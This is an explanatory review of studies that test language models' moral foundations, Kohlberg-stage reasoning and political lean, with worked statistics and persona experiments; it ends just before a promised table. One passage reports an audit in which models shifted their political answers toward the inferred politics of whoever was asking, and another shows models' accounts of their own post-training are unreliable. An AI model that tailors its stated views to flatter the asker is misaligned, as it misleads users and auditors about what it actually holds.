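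The rankings alone do not support Haidt's reading, because people in general tend to put care and fairness first and a ranking does not show by how much.

To test the political reading directly, Neuman and colleagues gave the seven models twelve scales, most of them standard measures of political attitudes. Each model also estimated how a typical politically active American would answer. On average, the models' own answers were to the left of that estimate by 13 percent of a scale's range. ChatGPT was furthest left, at 34 percent, while Gemini had no measurable lean. Using the models' own estimates as the baseline is a weakness, but using the scale midpoints instead made almost no difference.

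Other researchers have found the same lean by different methods. Stanford's business school describes a study in which more than 10,000 people in the United States rated answers from 24 models to political questions. They saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 original questions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) criticises many of the questionnaire studies for poor methods but treats their sheer number as convincing. A large number of studies is weaker evidence if they share the same faults, so ratings of ordinary answers add more than another questionnaire would.

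The explanation based on the general good is harder to test, because much of the evidence for it comes from models' accounts of themselves. It does predict that a model's answers should stay the same whoever asks, since the best outcome for everyone does not depend on the asker's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that answers changed with the asker's apparent politics. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three instruments when the prompt did not identify the asker. They moved right when the asker appeared to be a conservative Republican, and rightward shifts outweighed leftward ones by a factor of eight. The models that began furthest left tended to move most, though they also had the most room to move.

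This result also counts against a simple version of Haidt's reading, in which each model has a fixed political outlook. At least part of a model's lean seems to depend on the audience it infers.

The two readings are compatible, because Haidt's remark describes where the answers fall politically and the reply offers a reason for them. Someone can support public health care because it seems best for everyone and still be on the left. A better test would use issues where the left-wing position doesn't seem best for everyone. Most economists, for example, think rent control does more harm than good, but it is more popular on the left than on the right. A model that answered only according to the general good should express doubts about it.

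### How far to trust a model's account of itself

Neuman and colleagues also used the political scales to check the models' self-reports. They asked the models how they would have answered without post-training. On average, the models' answers implied that post-training had moved them 11 percent to the left. Neuman and colleagues then gave the scales to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after post-training and found the same shift. They treat the match as support for the self-reports.

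The match is weaker in detail. Of the seven chatbots, only Meta AI estimated that it would have been slightly more liberal without post-training. That implies a shift in the opposite direction from the one Neuman and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1, although Meta AI ran on a later version, Llama 4.

The 11 percent average shift across twelve scales also comes mostly from one scale, which measures sexist attitudes. Post-training moved the model 95 percent of the range to the left on that scale, and without it the average shift is about 3 percent. The model's answers before post-training were hardly coherent either. It chose the most liberal option on every item of one political index but scored 68 out of 72 on right-wing authoritarianism. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) provides better evidence that the left lean grows in post-training. In that study, models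 without post-training also wrote mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, but the skew was generally milder than in chatbots.

If models cannot reliably report how post-training changed their political answers, researchers have little reason to trust their estimates of how often they reason at Stage 5 and need to examine the models' answers directly.

### Coding the Heinz dilemma twice

All six models in the January study said that Heinz should steal the drug, so their verdicts do not distinguish them, but their reasons might. The table shows how each framework would code six invented justifications for the theft.

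| | Why Heinz should steal the drug | Foundation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | His wife is suffering, and a good husband could not ignore that | Care | 3 |
| B | Any society worth having must prevent avoidable deaths before it protects profits | Care | 5 |
| C | The druggist is cheating Heinz, so Heinz can cheat him back | Fairness | 2 |
| D | Nobody would accept the druggist's terms without knowing whether they would be the druggist or the patient | Fairness | 6 |
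| E | Society depends on marriage, which would collapse if spouses gave up on each other when it got difficult | Loyalty | 4 |
| F | Our faith teaches that life is sacred, and our community depends on people living by its teachings | Purity or authority | 4 |

The foundation coding groups C with D, although C is about getting even and D is a principle that would apply to anyone. The stage coding separates those two but groups E with F, although someone moved by loyalty to a spouse and someone moved by religious teaching may disagree about many other cases.

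Even the foundation is sometimes a matter of judgement. In F, a coder could emphasise either the sacredness of life or the authority of the faith. A more common problem is the short answer "she has a right to live". Neuman and colleagues list rights under fairness, but the answer is also about preventing a death, which belongs to care. Its stage is unclear too, because speakers at Stages 4 and 5 could both give this answer for different reasons.

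Six models that all argued like B would get the same foundation label and stage number, though they might give very different advice about what Heinz should do next. One might tell him to turn himself in and repay the druggist when he can, while another might say that he owes the druggist nothing. They might also disagree about whether he should steal for a stranger.

### Scoring the same answers on both scales

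Heinz is also so famous that a model's reasons may not be its own. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote six new dilemmas for *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, including one about dangerous surgery on a very ill child and one about protecting a refugee. Seven models answered them and mostly made the same choices. All seven agreed on one dilemma, and only one model disagreed on each of three others. The largest split, four to three, was over how a starving outpost should survive.

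GPT-4o then judged the answers, including its own, and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasized each foundation and each Kohlberg stage. Both sets of scores describe the same answers, so this is closer to a paired measurement than the self-descriptions are.

The first two columns of numbers below are the published averages across the five foundations and across the six stages. The last two are calculated from the published scores. The gap is the individualizing mean minus the binding mean, as before. The post-conventional lead is the mean for Stages 5 and 6 minus the mean for Stages 1 to 4.

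| Model | Foundation average | Stage average | Gap | Post-conventional lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 82.1 | 88.4 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.7 | 86.6 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2 | 77.5 | 85.3 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 77.5 | 84.9 | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.9 | 80.4 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Perplexity | 74.9 | 82.5 | 12.2 | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.7 | 82.1 | 10.8 | 5.0 |

Neuman and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two frameworks, but their published ranks are enough to calculate one. If d is the difference between a model's rank on the foundation average and its rank on the stage average, and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

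ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)].

Four of the seven models have the same rank on both averages. Perplexity and Mistral each differ by one place and DeepSeek by two, so the squared rank differences sum to 6 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 36/336 = 0.89. Identical rankings would give a ρ of 1.

That is weaker evidence than it looks that content and sophistication go together, because the two averages measure neither. A high average across all five foundations means that a model scored high on everything from care to purity, but doesn't show which foundations it favours. The stage average has a further problem. Kohlberg's stages are alternative ways of justifying a choice, so a good Stage 6 argument should not also get a high score for obedience and punishment, which is Stage 1. Yet a high Stage 1 score raises this average as much as a high Stage 6 score does.

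The scores look more like a general impression of quality. Claude 3.5 came first on all five foundations and all six stages, including Stage 1. GPT-4o came second on all eleven, tying with Gemini on one. GPT-4o also graded the models on qualities such as clarity and depth of explanation, and the resulting ranking correlates with the stage ranking at 0.93. Neuman and colleagues warn that a model judge may reward elaborate explanations. But length alone cannot explain the ranking, because Mistral wrote the longest answers of the six models with a reported word count and came second to last.

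The gap and the post-conventional lead are closer to what the two frameworks are meant to measure, because subtraction removes a judge's tendency to score one model higher on everything. Their correlation (Pearson's r) is only 0.05. This shows that the 0.89 correlation came from the overall level of the scores, but with seven models that barely differ on either measure, it can't show that content and sophistication are unrelated.

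The judge's written comments do not always match its scores either. It described DeepSeek R1's reasoning as rule-based, but gave it the lowest score of the seven models on Stage 4, which concerns law and social order.

### Almost identical profiles?

Neuman and colleagues conclude that the models' foundation profiles are almost identical, because the cosine similarity between any two of them is close to 1. For profiles a and b, this is

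cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ [√(Σ aᵢ²) × √(Σ bᵢ²)].

But cosine similarity is almost bound to be close to 1 when every score falls between 65 and 92. GPT-4o scored 85 for care, 90 for fairness, 75 for loyalty, 80 for authority and 70 for purity. A respondent who gave all five foundations the same score would have a similarity of 0.996 with that profile. Even a respondent with the opposite priorities, scoring 75 for care, 70 for fairness, 85 for loyalty, 80 for authority and 90 for purity, would reach 0.98.

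The order of the scores is better evidence of similarity. The judge scored fairness highest for all seven models, followed by care, authority, loyalty and purity. But this order may reflect the dilemmas or the judge as much as the models. Dilemmas about surgery and refugees offer few occasions to appeal to purity, and a judge with a fixed bias about how models reason could produce the same order for every model.

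It also conflicts with GPT-4o's self-ranking from July, which put purity third, loyalty fourth and authority fifth. When GPT-4o judged its own answers to the dilemmas, the order of those three was reversed. Both methods show a broad preference for care and fairness, but the order within each group differs.

Coleman, Neuman and colleagues (2025), in *The Convergent Ethics of AI?*, also combined direct questions with established dilemmas, applying both frameworks to six models. All six prioritised care and fairness over authority, loyalty and purity. This adds to the evidence that models rank the foundations similarly, but testing whether the models that favour care and fairness most also reason at higher stages requires models that differ.

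Separate studies of similar models suggest that models can have different moral foundations profiles but the same Kohlberg stage scores. In Kirgis's study, the profiles of Meta's models were closer to those of ordinary Americans than the profiles of OpenAI's newer models were. Kasat and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models the same average stage. The studies used different prompts and mostly different model versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

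### What a proper pairing would need

No published study appears to have given the same models both the MFQ and the DIT and correlated the results. The closest to a shared set of materials is UniMoral, a collection of moral dilemmas in six languages from *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025). Kumar and Jurgens started with 18 scenarios in Kohlberg's tradition, taken from his interview, the DIT and Lind's Moral Competence Test. They removed two repeats, had a Llama model write nine variations on each of the remaining 16, and added 200 dilemmas from Reddit.

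People who annotated the dilemmas chose between two actions and completed the MFQ-2, which measured their moral foundations profiles. For some of the dilemmas, they also explained their choices and rated how well each action fitted ethical principles such as following rules or doing good for the majority. Those ratings cover the content of moral reasoning, which does not determine a person's Kohlberg stage, because a utilitarian argument can be crude or careful.

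UniMoral has 582 fully annotated responses in each language. Trained coders could assign Kohlberg stages to the explanations without seeing the writers' MFQ-2 scores. The same people would then have scores on both frameworks. Models could then answer the same dilemmas and take the MFQ-2 in a separate conversation, so that neither set of answers influenced the other.

The study would also need many more than seven models. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85 independent respondents. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so 85 models would provide fewer than 85 independent observations.

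## Whether stage scores already contain political content

If a study with enough models found that those favouring care and fairness also had higher stage scores, one possible explanation would be that better reasoning leads to those values. Another would be that the test gives higher scores for holding those values, which would build the correlation into the test. Psychologists have argued about this second possibility since 1983, mostly using the DIT and human respondents.

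### Answering as a radical

In *The relationship between moral reasoning and political orientation* (1983), Emler, Renwick and Malone had students take the DIT as themselves and again as a conservative or a radical would. Left-wing students had the highest P-scores when they answered as themselves. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a radical.

The second result is more damaging. If the P-score measured an ability, pretending should not raise it, just as a student who cannot solve an equation will not solve it by pretending to be a mathematician. The right-wing students could evidently pick out post-conventional considerations but usually preferred others. Emler and his colleagues concluded that, among adults, the difference between conventional and principled reasoning is ideological. They wrote that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large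 one and the same thing", a claim that Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) quote and dispute in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*.

The result also fits badly with Rest's finding that adolescents preferred the most advanced arguments they heard. The right-wing students may have understood the post-conventional considerations and still preferred others, or they may have recognised them as things left-wing people say without following the reasoning. Either way, the P-score would not measure sophistication alone.

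Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, repeated the test with 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture. They completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own political perspective and from a contrasting one. Markoulis interpreted the results as support for Emler, but warned that understanding an argument differs from telling it apart from others, and that the instructions may have affected the responses. An experiment in accounting research, *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), found further evidence of political bias in the DIT.

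### Can people fake a higher score?

Thoma, Barnett and colleagues, writing for Rest's group, replied to a 1998 follow-up by Emler and two colleagues in *What does the DIT measure?* (1999). They agreed that political and moral reasoning overlap and that new instructions can change DIT scores, but denied that this was direct evidence about the test's validity. The reply has some merit, because a student answering as a radical is predicting someone else's choices rather than deciding what matters. But it does not explain why the scores went up, since anyone can lower their score on a test of ability by deliberately giving wrong answers, while raising it should be much harder.

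One experiment did find that people could not fake a high score on the DIT. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer as someone with high or low principles of justice would. Hau took the result as support for Kohlberg's view that the test measures how people are able to think.

These findings can both be right if a high P-score requires a person to understand the post-conventional considerations and to prefer them. Hau's students may not have understood them well enough to pick them out, whatever role they played. Emler's students were older and may have understood them well enough that their own scores depended mainly on preference. The instructions also differed. The word "radical" suggests particular political opinions, such as distrust of the police, while "high principles of justice" tells a 13-year-old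 little about which items to choose. Giving both instructions to both age groups would show whether age or wording made the difference.

Current language models can explain all six stages and write an argument at each of them, so a lack of understanding probably limits their scores much less than it limits a child's. Differences between their scores would then mostly reflect which considerations they prefer, the part of the score that Emler called political. Giving a model a political persona essentially repeats Emler's experiment with a model in place of the human respondent.

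### Correlated but not identical

Narvaez and colleagues do not deny that liberals score higher. They cite a review by Rest's group that found 37 statistically significant associations between the DIT and liberal political attitudes, mostly correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. (A count of significant results leaves out any studies that found nothing, so the typical correlation may be lower.)

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which here is between 16 and 36 percent. This understates the overlap, because random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The usual correction is

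corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

The DIT's reliability in the study by Narvaez and colleagues was 0.71. If a political measure is equally reliable, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.50 to 0.70 (0.50 ÷ 0.71), or about half the variance shared. A correlation of 0.60, the top of the range, rises to 0.85, or about 71 percent shared. The DIT and the political measure could therefore overlap substantially, but even a correlation of 0.85 is too low for them to be measuring the same thing.

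Narvaez and colleagues explain the correlation as an effect of moral development on political views. In their account, people who reason at Stage 4 support existing authorities and established practices, while people who reason post-conventionally hold authorities to account and support only the practices that serve ideals the community shares. Since conservative positions more often defend authority and established practice, post-conventional thinkers tend to prefer liberal positions.

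To show that the DIT helps predict support for civil liberties beyond what political identity alone predicts, researchers surveyed two Protestant congregations in the same Minnesota neighbourhood, one with a liberal reputation and one with a conservative one. They then repeated the study with university students. They measured support for civil liberties with a 40-item questionnaire, which included items on banning books by people involved in "un-American activities" and on regulating religious cults.

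| Average | Baptist church | United Church of Christ | University students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 50 | 46 | 62 |
| Political conservatism, 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 3.09 | 2.85 |
| Religious fundamentalism, 15 to 75 | 71.9 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| P-score | 32.4 | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Stage 4 score | 28.0 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| Support for civil liberties, 40 to 200 | 128.4 | 149.7 | 159.2 |

The Baptists were the better educated of the two congregations, so education does not explain why they had lower P-scores.

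With P for the P-score, F for fundamentalism and C for political conservatism, the best prediction for the 96 churchgoers was

support for civil liberties = constant + 0.59P − 0.63F − 4.92C.

For two people with the same religious and political scores, the formula predicts that the one whose P-score is 20 points higher will score 11.8 points higher on civil liberties. The three measures together had a multiple correlation of 0.79 with civil liberties scores, accounting for 62 percent of the variance. The church a person belonged to accounted for only 27 percent. The formula, applied unchanged to the 62 students, gave predictions that correlated at 0.77 with their actual scores.

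The regression results also imply that, after adjusting for religion and politics, the P-score still correlated with support for civil liberties at about 0.49 among the churchgoers and 0.40 among the students. Among the churchgoers, the P-score had a larger standardised weight (0.40) than political identity (0.22). Political identity had the larger weight among the students (0.52, compared with 0.27 for the P-score), unlike in research Narvaez has cited, where moral reasoning predicted policy attitudes better than politics or religion did.

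These results rule out the simplest version of Emler's claim, that the P-score is just an indirect measure of whether someone is liberal. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it measures political values. The study measured political identity with a single question, and many people's views on rights do not match the label they choose. Narvaez and colleagues considered a longer measure based on policy opinions but left it out, partly because it was too similar to the outcome. The 30 controversial items on the civil liberties questionnaire were selected from 112 because they best separated a group known for defending civil liberties from one that defended them more selectively, so a P-score that measured commitment to individual rights would predict those answers very well.

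When Rest, Thoma and colleagues compared possible new ways to score the test in 1997, one of their six criteria was how well a score correlated with civil-libertarian attitudes. They used this criterion because, on their theory, post-conventional thinkers should defend rights. But because they chose the scoring method partly for its correlation with political attitudes, that correlation isn't independent evidence that the method measures development.

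The correlation of 0.51 between fundamentalism and the Stage 4 score, across the churchgoers and students together, is harder to explain by overlapping content. The fundamentalism scale covers beliefs such as the virgin birth, while the Stage 4 considerations concern matters such as a citizen's duty to report an escaped criminal, so the two have little wording in common. Narvaez and colleagues suggest that religious belief and moral reasoning influence each other. People who are coming to appreciate the need for social order may be attracted to a religion with clear rules, and a religion that forbids questioning its authority may keep them from moving on to post-conventional reasoning. Fundamentalism was highest among people with middling P-scores, which fits this account. Still, a general inclination to defer to authority could produce both the religious beliefs and the Stage 4 choices,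 and that inclination would count as content.

### What the considerations appeal to

Narvaez and colleagues also reply that post-conventional thought is broader than liberalism. They define it as reasoning from ideals for organising society that people could share and that are open to public scrutiny and debate. Such ideals can be used to criticise the left as well as the right. They count communitarian philosophers, who stress the claims of community, as post-conventional thinkers, and describe two of them, Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer, as right-wing. But Walzer was an editor of the left-wing magazine *Dissent* for decades, so he is a poor example of conservative post-conventional thought.

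The broader definition of the stage would include a speaker who defended Heinz with a principle of loyalty that any society could adopt. But her P-score depends on how she ranks the considerations printed on the test. If none of them expresses a principle like hers, she has to give her ranking points to others, and the broader definition would not raise her score.

The rows below compare the DIT with the MFQ to show where they overlap. The first row draws on the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, and the second on the considerations that Narvaez and colleagues describe.

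| DIT score | What its considerations appeal to | Similar concerns on the MFQ |
|---|---|---|
| Personal interests (Stages 2 and 3) | Advantage to oneself, fair exchange, good intentions, good relationships, approval | Some fairness, care and loyalty |
| Maintaining norms (Stage 4) | Obeying civil rules, punishing crime, citizens' duties, respect for university authorities | Authority: whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority |
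| Post-conventional (Stages 5 and 6) | Basic rights, human dignity and ideals that everyone could share | Fairness: whether someone was denied his or her rights. Care: compassion for those who suffer |

The DIT's ranking makes the overlap matter more, because any point a respondent gives to a Stage 4 consideration cannot go to a post-conventional one. A respondent can rate authority and fairness equally high on the MFQ but has to put one above the other on the DIT.

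A simple model shows how far content alone could raise a P-score. Imagine a respondent who understands none of the arguments and picks considerations only because they mention rights, fairness or someone's welfare. Suppose a story has k post-conventional considerations, all of which mention these things, and m others that do too. If the respondent fills the four places at random from these k + m considerations, each place has a k ÷ (k + m) chance of going to a post-conventional one. The average P-score is therefore

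P = 100 × k ÷ (k + m).

With four post-conventional considerations in a list of 12, the results are as follows.

| How the respondent chooses | Average P-score |
|---|---|
| Care and fairness words, no other consideration matches | 100 |
| Care and fairness words, two others match | 67 |
| Care and fairness words, three others match | 57 |
| Care and fairness words, four others match | 50 |
| Entirely at random | 33 |
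| Authority words, four considerations match and all are Stage 4 | 0 |

These respondents do no reasoning, yet their scores span the whole scale. With three other matches, the care-and-fairness respondent scores as high as a typical graduate student. A respondent who valued authority, also without reasoning, would score like someone at Stage 4.

Real respondents are less crude than this model, and the ages at which people get high scores are evidence against it. Junior high school pupils surely care about suffering and unfairness, so they should score above chance if responding to words about rights and welfare were enough, but they score below it. Some of them may be choosing the personal-interest considerations about love and fair exchange, which also match those concerns, but this alone would put them below chance only if they preferred those considerations to the post-conventional ones.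 Understanding therefore seems to affect people's scores, at least up to some age. The DIT's meaningless considerations would not identify someone who looks for words about rights.

This kind of matching is more plausible in a language model, because it was trained on so much text in which approved answers mention rights and dignity. Researchers could test for it by adding two of the Heinz arguments to the list of considerations, the post-conventional argument from loyalty and the Stage 2 argument from fairness, in which Heinz cheats the druggist back. A model that tracks sophistication should rank the loyalty argument higher, while one that matches words about fairness should rank the fairness argument higher.

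### Stages and foundations in the same people

If the overlap in content drives the scores, people who value authority should prefer Stage 4 arguments, and people who value care and fairness should prefer arguments from Stages 5 and 6. Trups-Kalne and Dimdins (2017), in *Relation between Social Conservatism, Moral Competence, Moral Orientations*, tested this in Latvia with 348 people and then another 361. They used the 30-item MFQ and, instead of the DIT, Lind's Moral Competence Test.

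Lind's test has two dilemmas, each with six arguments for what the character did and six against, with one from each Kohlberg stage on each side. Respondents rate each argument from −4 to +4. The ratings show how much a person likes the arguments from each stage. They are also used to calculate a competence score from 0 to 100, which is higher the more the ratings follow the quality of the arguments rather than the side the person agrees with.

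| Correlation between | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and binding foundations | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Competence and fairness | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Competence and care | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Stage 3 arguments and binding foundations | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Stage 4 arguments and authority | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Stage 5 arguments and individualizing foundations | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Stage 6 arguments and individualizing foundations | 0.10 | 0.23 |

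Most of the correlations between stages and foundations are close to zero, including the one between Stage 4 and authority, which should be the clearest. This is evidence against a simple version of the overlap argument, though only for Lind's test. His respondents rate each argument separately, so they can approve of both law and rights. DIT respondents have to choose between them when ranking, and this may be how political differences enter the P-score. Since they also rate every consideration before ranking any, researchers could check whether the correlation with politics is weaker in the ratings than in the rankings.

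The competence results need a different explanation. Trups-Kalne and Dimdiņš argue that tests of moral reasoning mostly reflect individualizing concerns, and that people who also value loyalty, authority and purity have more to weigh and so find it harder to be consistent. But if the test simply rewarded individualizing values, people who rated fairness highly should do better on it, and they did slightly worse. The dilemmas may matter more. One is about a doctor who ends a dying patient's life at her request, and many religious people have firm views about euthanasia. If they reject every argument on one side, good or bad, their competence score falls. In *Relation between Moral Competence and Religiosity*, a paper on the second sample, Trups-Kalne and Dimdiņš found that binding foundations statistically accounted for the lower competence of people with orthodox religious beliefs, which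 is compatible with this explanation.

Popoveniuc (2021), in *Moral Competence and Foundations of Moral Judgment*, gave the same two tests to 739 Romanian school and university students. Students who liked post-conventional arguments scored slightly higher on both the individualizing foundations (Kendall's tau of 0.15) and the binding ones (0.11). Tau tends to be smaller than an ordinary correlation, and these values correspond to ordinary correlations of roughly 0.24 and 0.18. Both correlations may partly reflect students who rate everything highly. For conventional arguments, the order was reversed, with a tau of 0.10 for the individualizing foundations and 0.12 for the binding ones. The differences are in the direction the overlap argument predicts, but they are tiny.

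Popoveniuc also disagrees with the Latvian explanation of competence. A preference for post-conventional arguments correlated more strongly with both groups of foundations among students with high competence (0.24 and 0.19) than among the rest (0.11 and 0.08). He suggests that competent people are better at applying all their values consistently, so having more values need not be a handicap.

Baril and Wright compared moral stages with moral foundations in 2012, and Glover and colleagues compared the DIT with the MFQ in the *Journal of Moral Education* in 2014, although Trups-Kalne and Dimdins later believed that nobody before them had directly studied the relation between the two approaches. Popoveniuc cites the 2014 study as agreeing with his own pattern, in which conventional reasoning goes more with the binding foundations and post-conventional reasoning more with the individualizing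 ones. His review also describes three studies by Gay and colleagues with inconsistent results. In the first, moral competence rose with fairness and fell with loyalty. The second found no relationship, and the third found only a negative relationship with the binding foundations.

The human evidence supports a moderate version of Emler's argument. The correlations between the DIT and politics are too large to ignore when interpreting a P-score, but the much weaker correlations on Lind's test suggest that the overlap with politics depends on the test's format as well as on Kohlberg's stages.

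### Do foundation profiles reflect ways of thinking?

Conversely, if education or abstract thinking changes how people answer the MFQ, a foundation profile would measure how people think as well as what they value.

Some experiments suggest that how people think affects which moral foundations they value. Napier and Luguri (2013), in *Moral Mind-Sets*, found that people prompted to think abstractly gave more weight to care and fairness and less to the binding foundations. According to PsyPost's *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness*, the shift was equally large for liberals and conservatives. Yilmaz and Saribay (2017), in *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*, reported a similar effect from prompting people to think analytically. But a later review, *Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political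 Attitudes*, describes conflicting findings, with abstract thinking sometimes making moral and political judgements more polarised and sometimes less.

Comparisons between people show a different pattern. Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues (2020), in *Bound together for God and country*, found that less analytical thinkers endorsed the binding foundations more strongly but did not differ on the individualizing ones. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, studied 1,320 people using the MFQ-2. Those with higher cognitive ability rated all six foundations, including care, as less important, according to GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less*. In Romania, by contrast, Popoveniuc's university students scored higher than his high school students on every foundation.

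An equal drop on every foundation does not change the gap between individualizing and binding foundations, but Napier and Luguri's experiment did change it. If abstract thinking has a similar effect on models, some of their tilt toward care and fairness could come from answering in general terms. This is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Kirgis found the tilt with vignettes about particular acts.

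Education complicates the interpretation of both instruments. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports that people with higher childhood intelligence tend to hold more progressive social attitudes as adults, though this depends heavily on whether they attended college. DIT scores are also closely tied to education, and college might raise them by improving how students reason, by making them more liberal, or both. Popoveniuc cites a study of Americans and Israelis by Gross (1996) in which differences in moral reasoning shrank considerably after controlling for education and socioeconomic status, but each of the study's four groups had only about 50 people. A better test would follow students whose political views stay the same throughout college. If their P-scores rose as much as other students' scores, a change in politics could not explain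 their increase.

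## How personas move each score

Emler's right-wing students raised their P-scores by answering as a radical would. Researchers can have a model role-play in the same way with a one-sentence prompt. They have tried this mostly with the MFQ, because they can check the role-play's accuracy against separate human averages for liberals and conservatives.

### A one-line political identity

Early results suggested that models were good at adopting a persona's moral views. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Meta's OPT models a liberal or conservative identity, and the models wrote text with the moral leanings typical of that side.

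Abdulhai and colleagues put prompts such as "You are politically liberal" before the MFQ. With a liberal prompt, GPT-3 DaVinci2 scored highest on care and fairness, much as real liberals do. With a conservative prompt, its scores were further from those of real conservatives than with no persona, mainly because its fairness score fell, and conservatives also care a lot about fairness. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism. But its profile without a persona was already close to the conservative average, so the prompt had little room to improve the match.

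They also tested whether such prompts change what a model does. DaVinci2 took part in a conversation about donating to the charity Save the Children and, if it agreed to give, chose an amount between $10 and $250. The average donation was $88 after the prompt "You do not like to cause harm", which they had picked to raise the care score. That was 39 percent less than the average of $145 after "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", which they had picked to raise the loyalty score.

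With no prompt it gave $93, about the same as with the harm prompt, so nearly all of the difference comes from the loyalty prompt. That prompt is about self-sacrifice, which could encourage giving whether or not the model puts more weight on loyalty. The political prompts add to this doubt, because conservatives value loyalty more than liberals do, yet the conservative persona gave only $24 on average and usually refused to donate. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which American conservatives donate more than liberals. The experiment shows that a short prompt can change a model's actions as well as its ratings, but not that the foundation scores explain the change. Several prompts for each foundation would be a better test.

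### Do the personas match real liberals and conservatives?

In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ to 12 open models. Each model completed it 50 times without a persona and 50 times with each of three personas, which were "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative. Münker compared the scores with those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples. On average, the liberal personas' scores differed from real liberals' scores by 0.67 points per foundation, while the conservative personas' scores differed from real conservatives' scores by 0.97.

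The distances suggest that the models made their conservative personas too extreme. Münker interprets the results as a left-leaning bias, but that would presumably make those personas too moderate. For at least eight of the 12 models, the moderate persona was closer to American conservatives than the conservative persona was. For Llama 3 70B, the moderate persona was 0.86 from American conservatives and the conservative persona was 1.50 from them. The conservative persona was even further from American moderates (1.85) and liberals (2.22), as one would expect if the model had exaggerated conservative views.

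In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) report the direction of the errors as well as their size. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna on statements from research by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. Some prompts only named a political ideology, while others gave one of 28 biographies based on survey data about American liberals and conservatives, such as a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

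The table shows how far the models' average ratings were above or below those of real liberals or conservatives. Some plus and minus signs in the published results contradict the differences between prompts, so the table uses the signs that are consistent with those differences.

| Foundation | Liberal, label only | Liberal, biography | Conservative, label only | Conservative, biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
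| Care | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

When given only the label "conservative", the models rated every foundation too high, but their relative ratings were about right. The gap between individualizing and binding foundations was only 0.14 larger than among real conservatives. With conservative biographies, the gap was 0.88 too small because the models greatly overstated authority and purity. With liberal biographies, it was 0.40 too large.

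Part of the exaggeration may come from the comparison, because many of the biographies combine nearly every trait associated with one side, and such a person is probably more conservative or liberal than the average person who accepts the label. The scale is also unclear, since Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe ratings from 1 to 6 but print a prompt that uses 0 to 5. A mismatch would shift all the models' scores equally, so it could explain why all the ratings are too high, but not the difference between labels and biographies.

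People make similar mistakes. Psychologist Mohammad Atari says in PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that liberals often get conservatives wrong and conservatives misread liberals in predictable ways. Asking human liberals to answer as conservatives would show whether a model's caricature of conservatives is worse than theirs.

### A hundred personas not chosen for politics

Costa and colleagues tested 15 models from six families using 100 personas from a large existing collection. The personas included a tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora and a fan of the Real Salt Lake soccer team. They asked each model every MFQ item ten times per persona, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. They calculated moral robustness, or how steady a model's answers are within one persona, and moral susceptibility, or how much its average answers differ between personas.

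Write μ(p, q) for the average rating of item q under persona p, and σ(p, q) for the standard deviation of the repeated ratings. With P personas and Q items, robustness is

R = 1 ÷ [(1/PQ) × Σ σ(p, q)],

where the sum runs over every pair of persona and item. Susceptibility is

S = (1/Q) × Σ τ(q), with τ(q) = √[(1/P) × Σ (μ(p, q) − μ̄(q))²],

where μ̄(q) is the average of μ(p, q) across personas. In other words, τ(q) is the spread of the personas' averages on one item, and S is the mean of those spreads.

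Suppose a model rates one loyalty item four times as a football fan, giving 4, 4, 5 and 5, and four times as a statistician, giving 1 each time. The standard deviations are 0.58 and 0, which average 0.29, so robustness (R), the reciprocal of that average, is about 3.5. The mean ratings for the two personas are 4.5 and 1. Each is 1.75 from their midpoint, so susceptibility (S) is 1.75. A model that ignored its personas and always answered 3 would have infinite robustness and zero susceptibility, so high robustness alone does not indicate good role-play.

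These are the results for seven of the models. The third column is 1/R, the typical spread of repeated answers in rating points.

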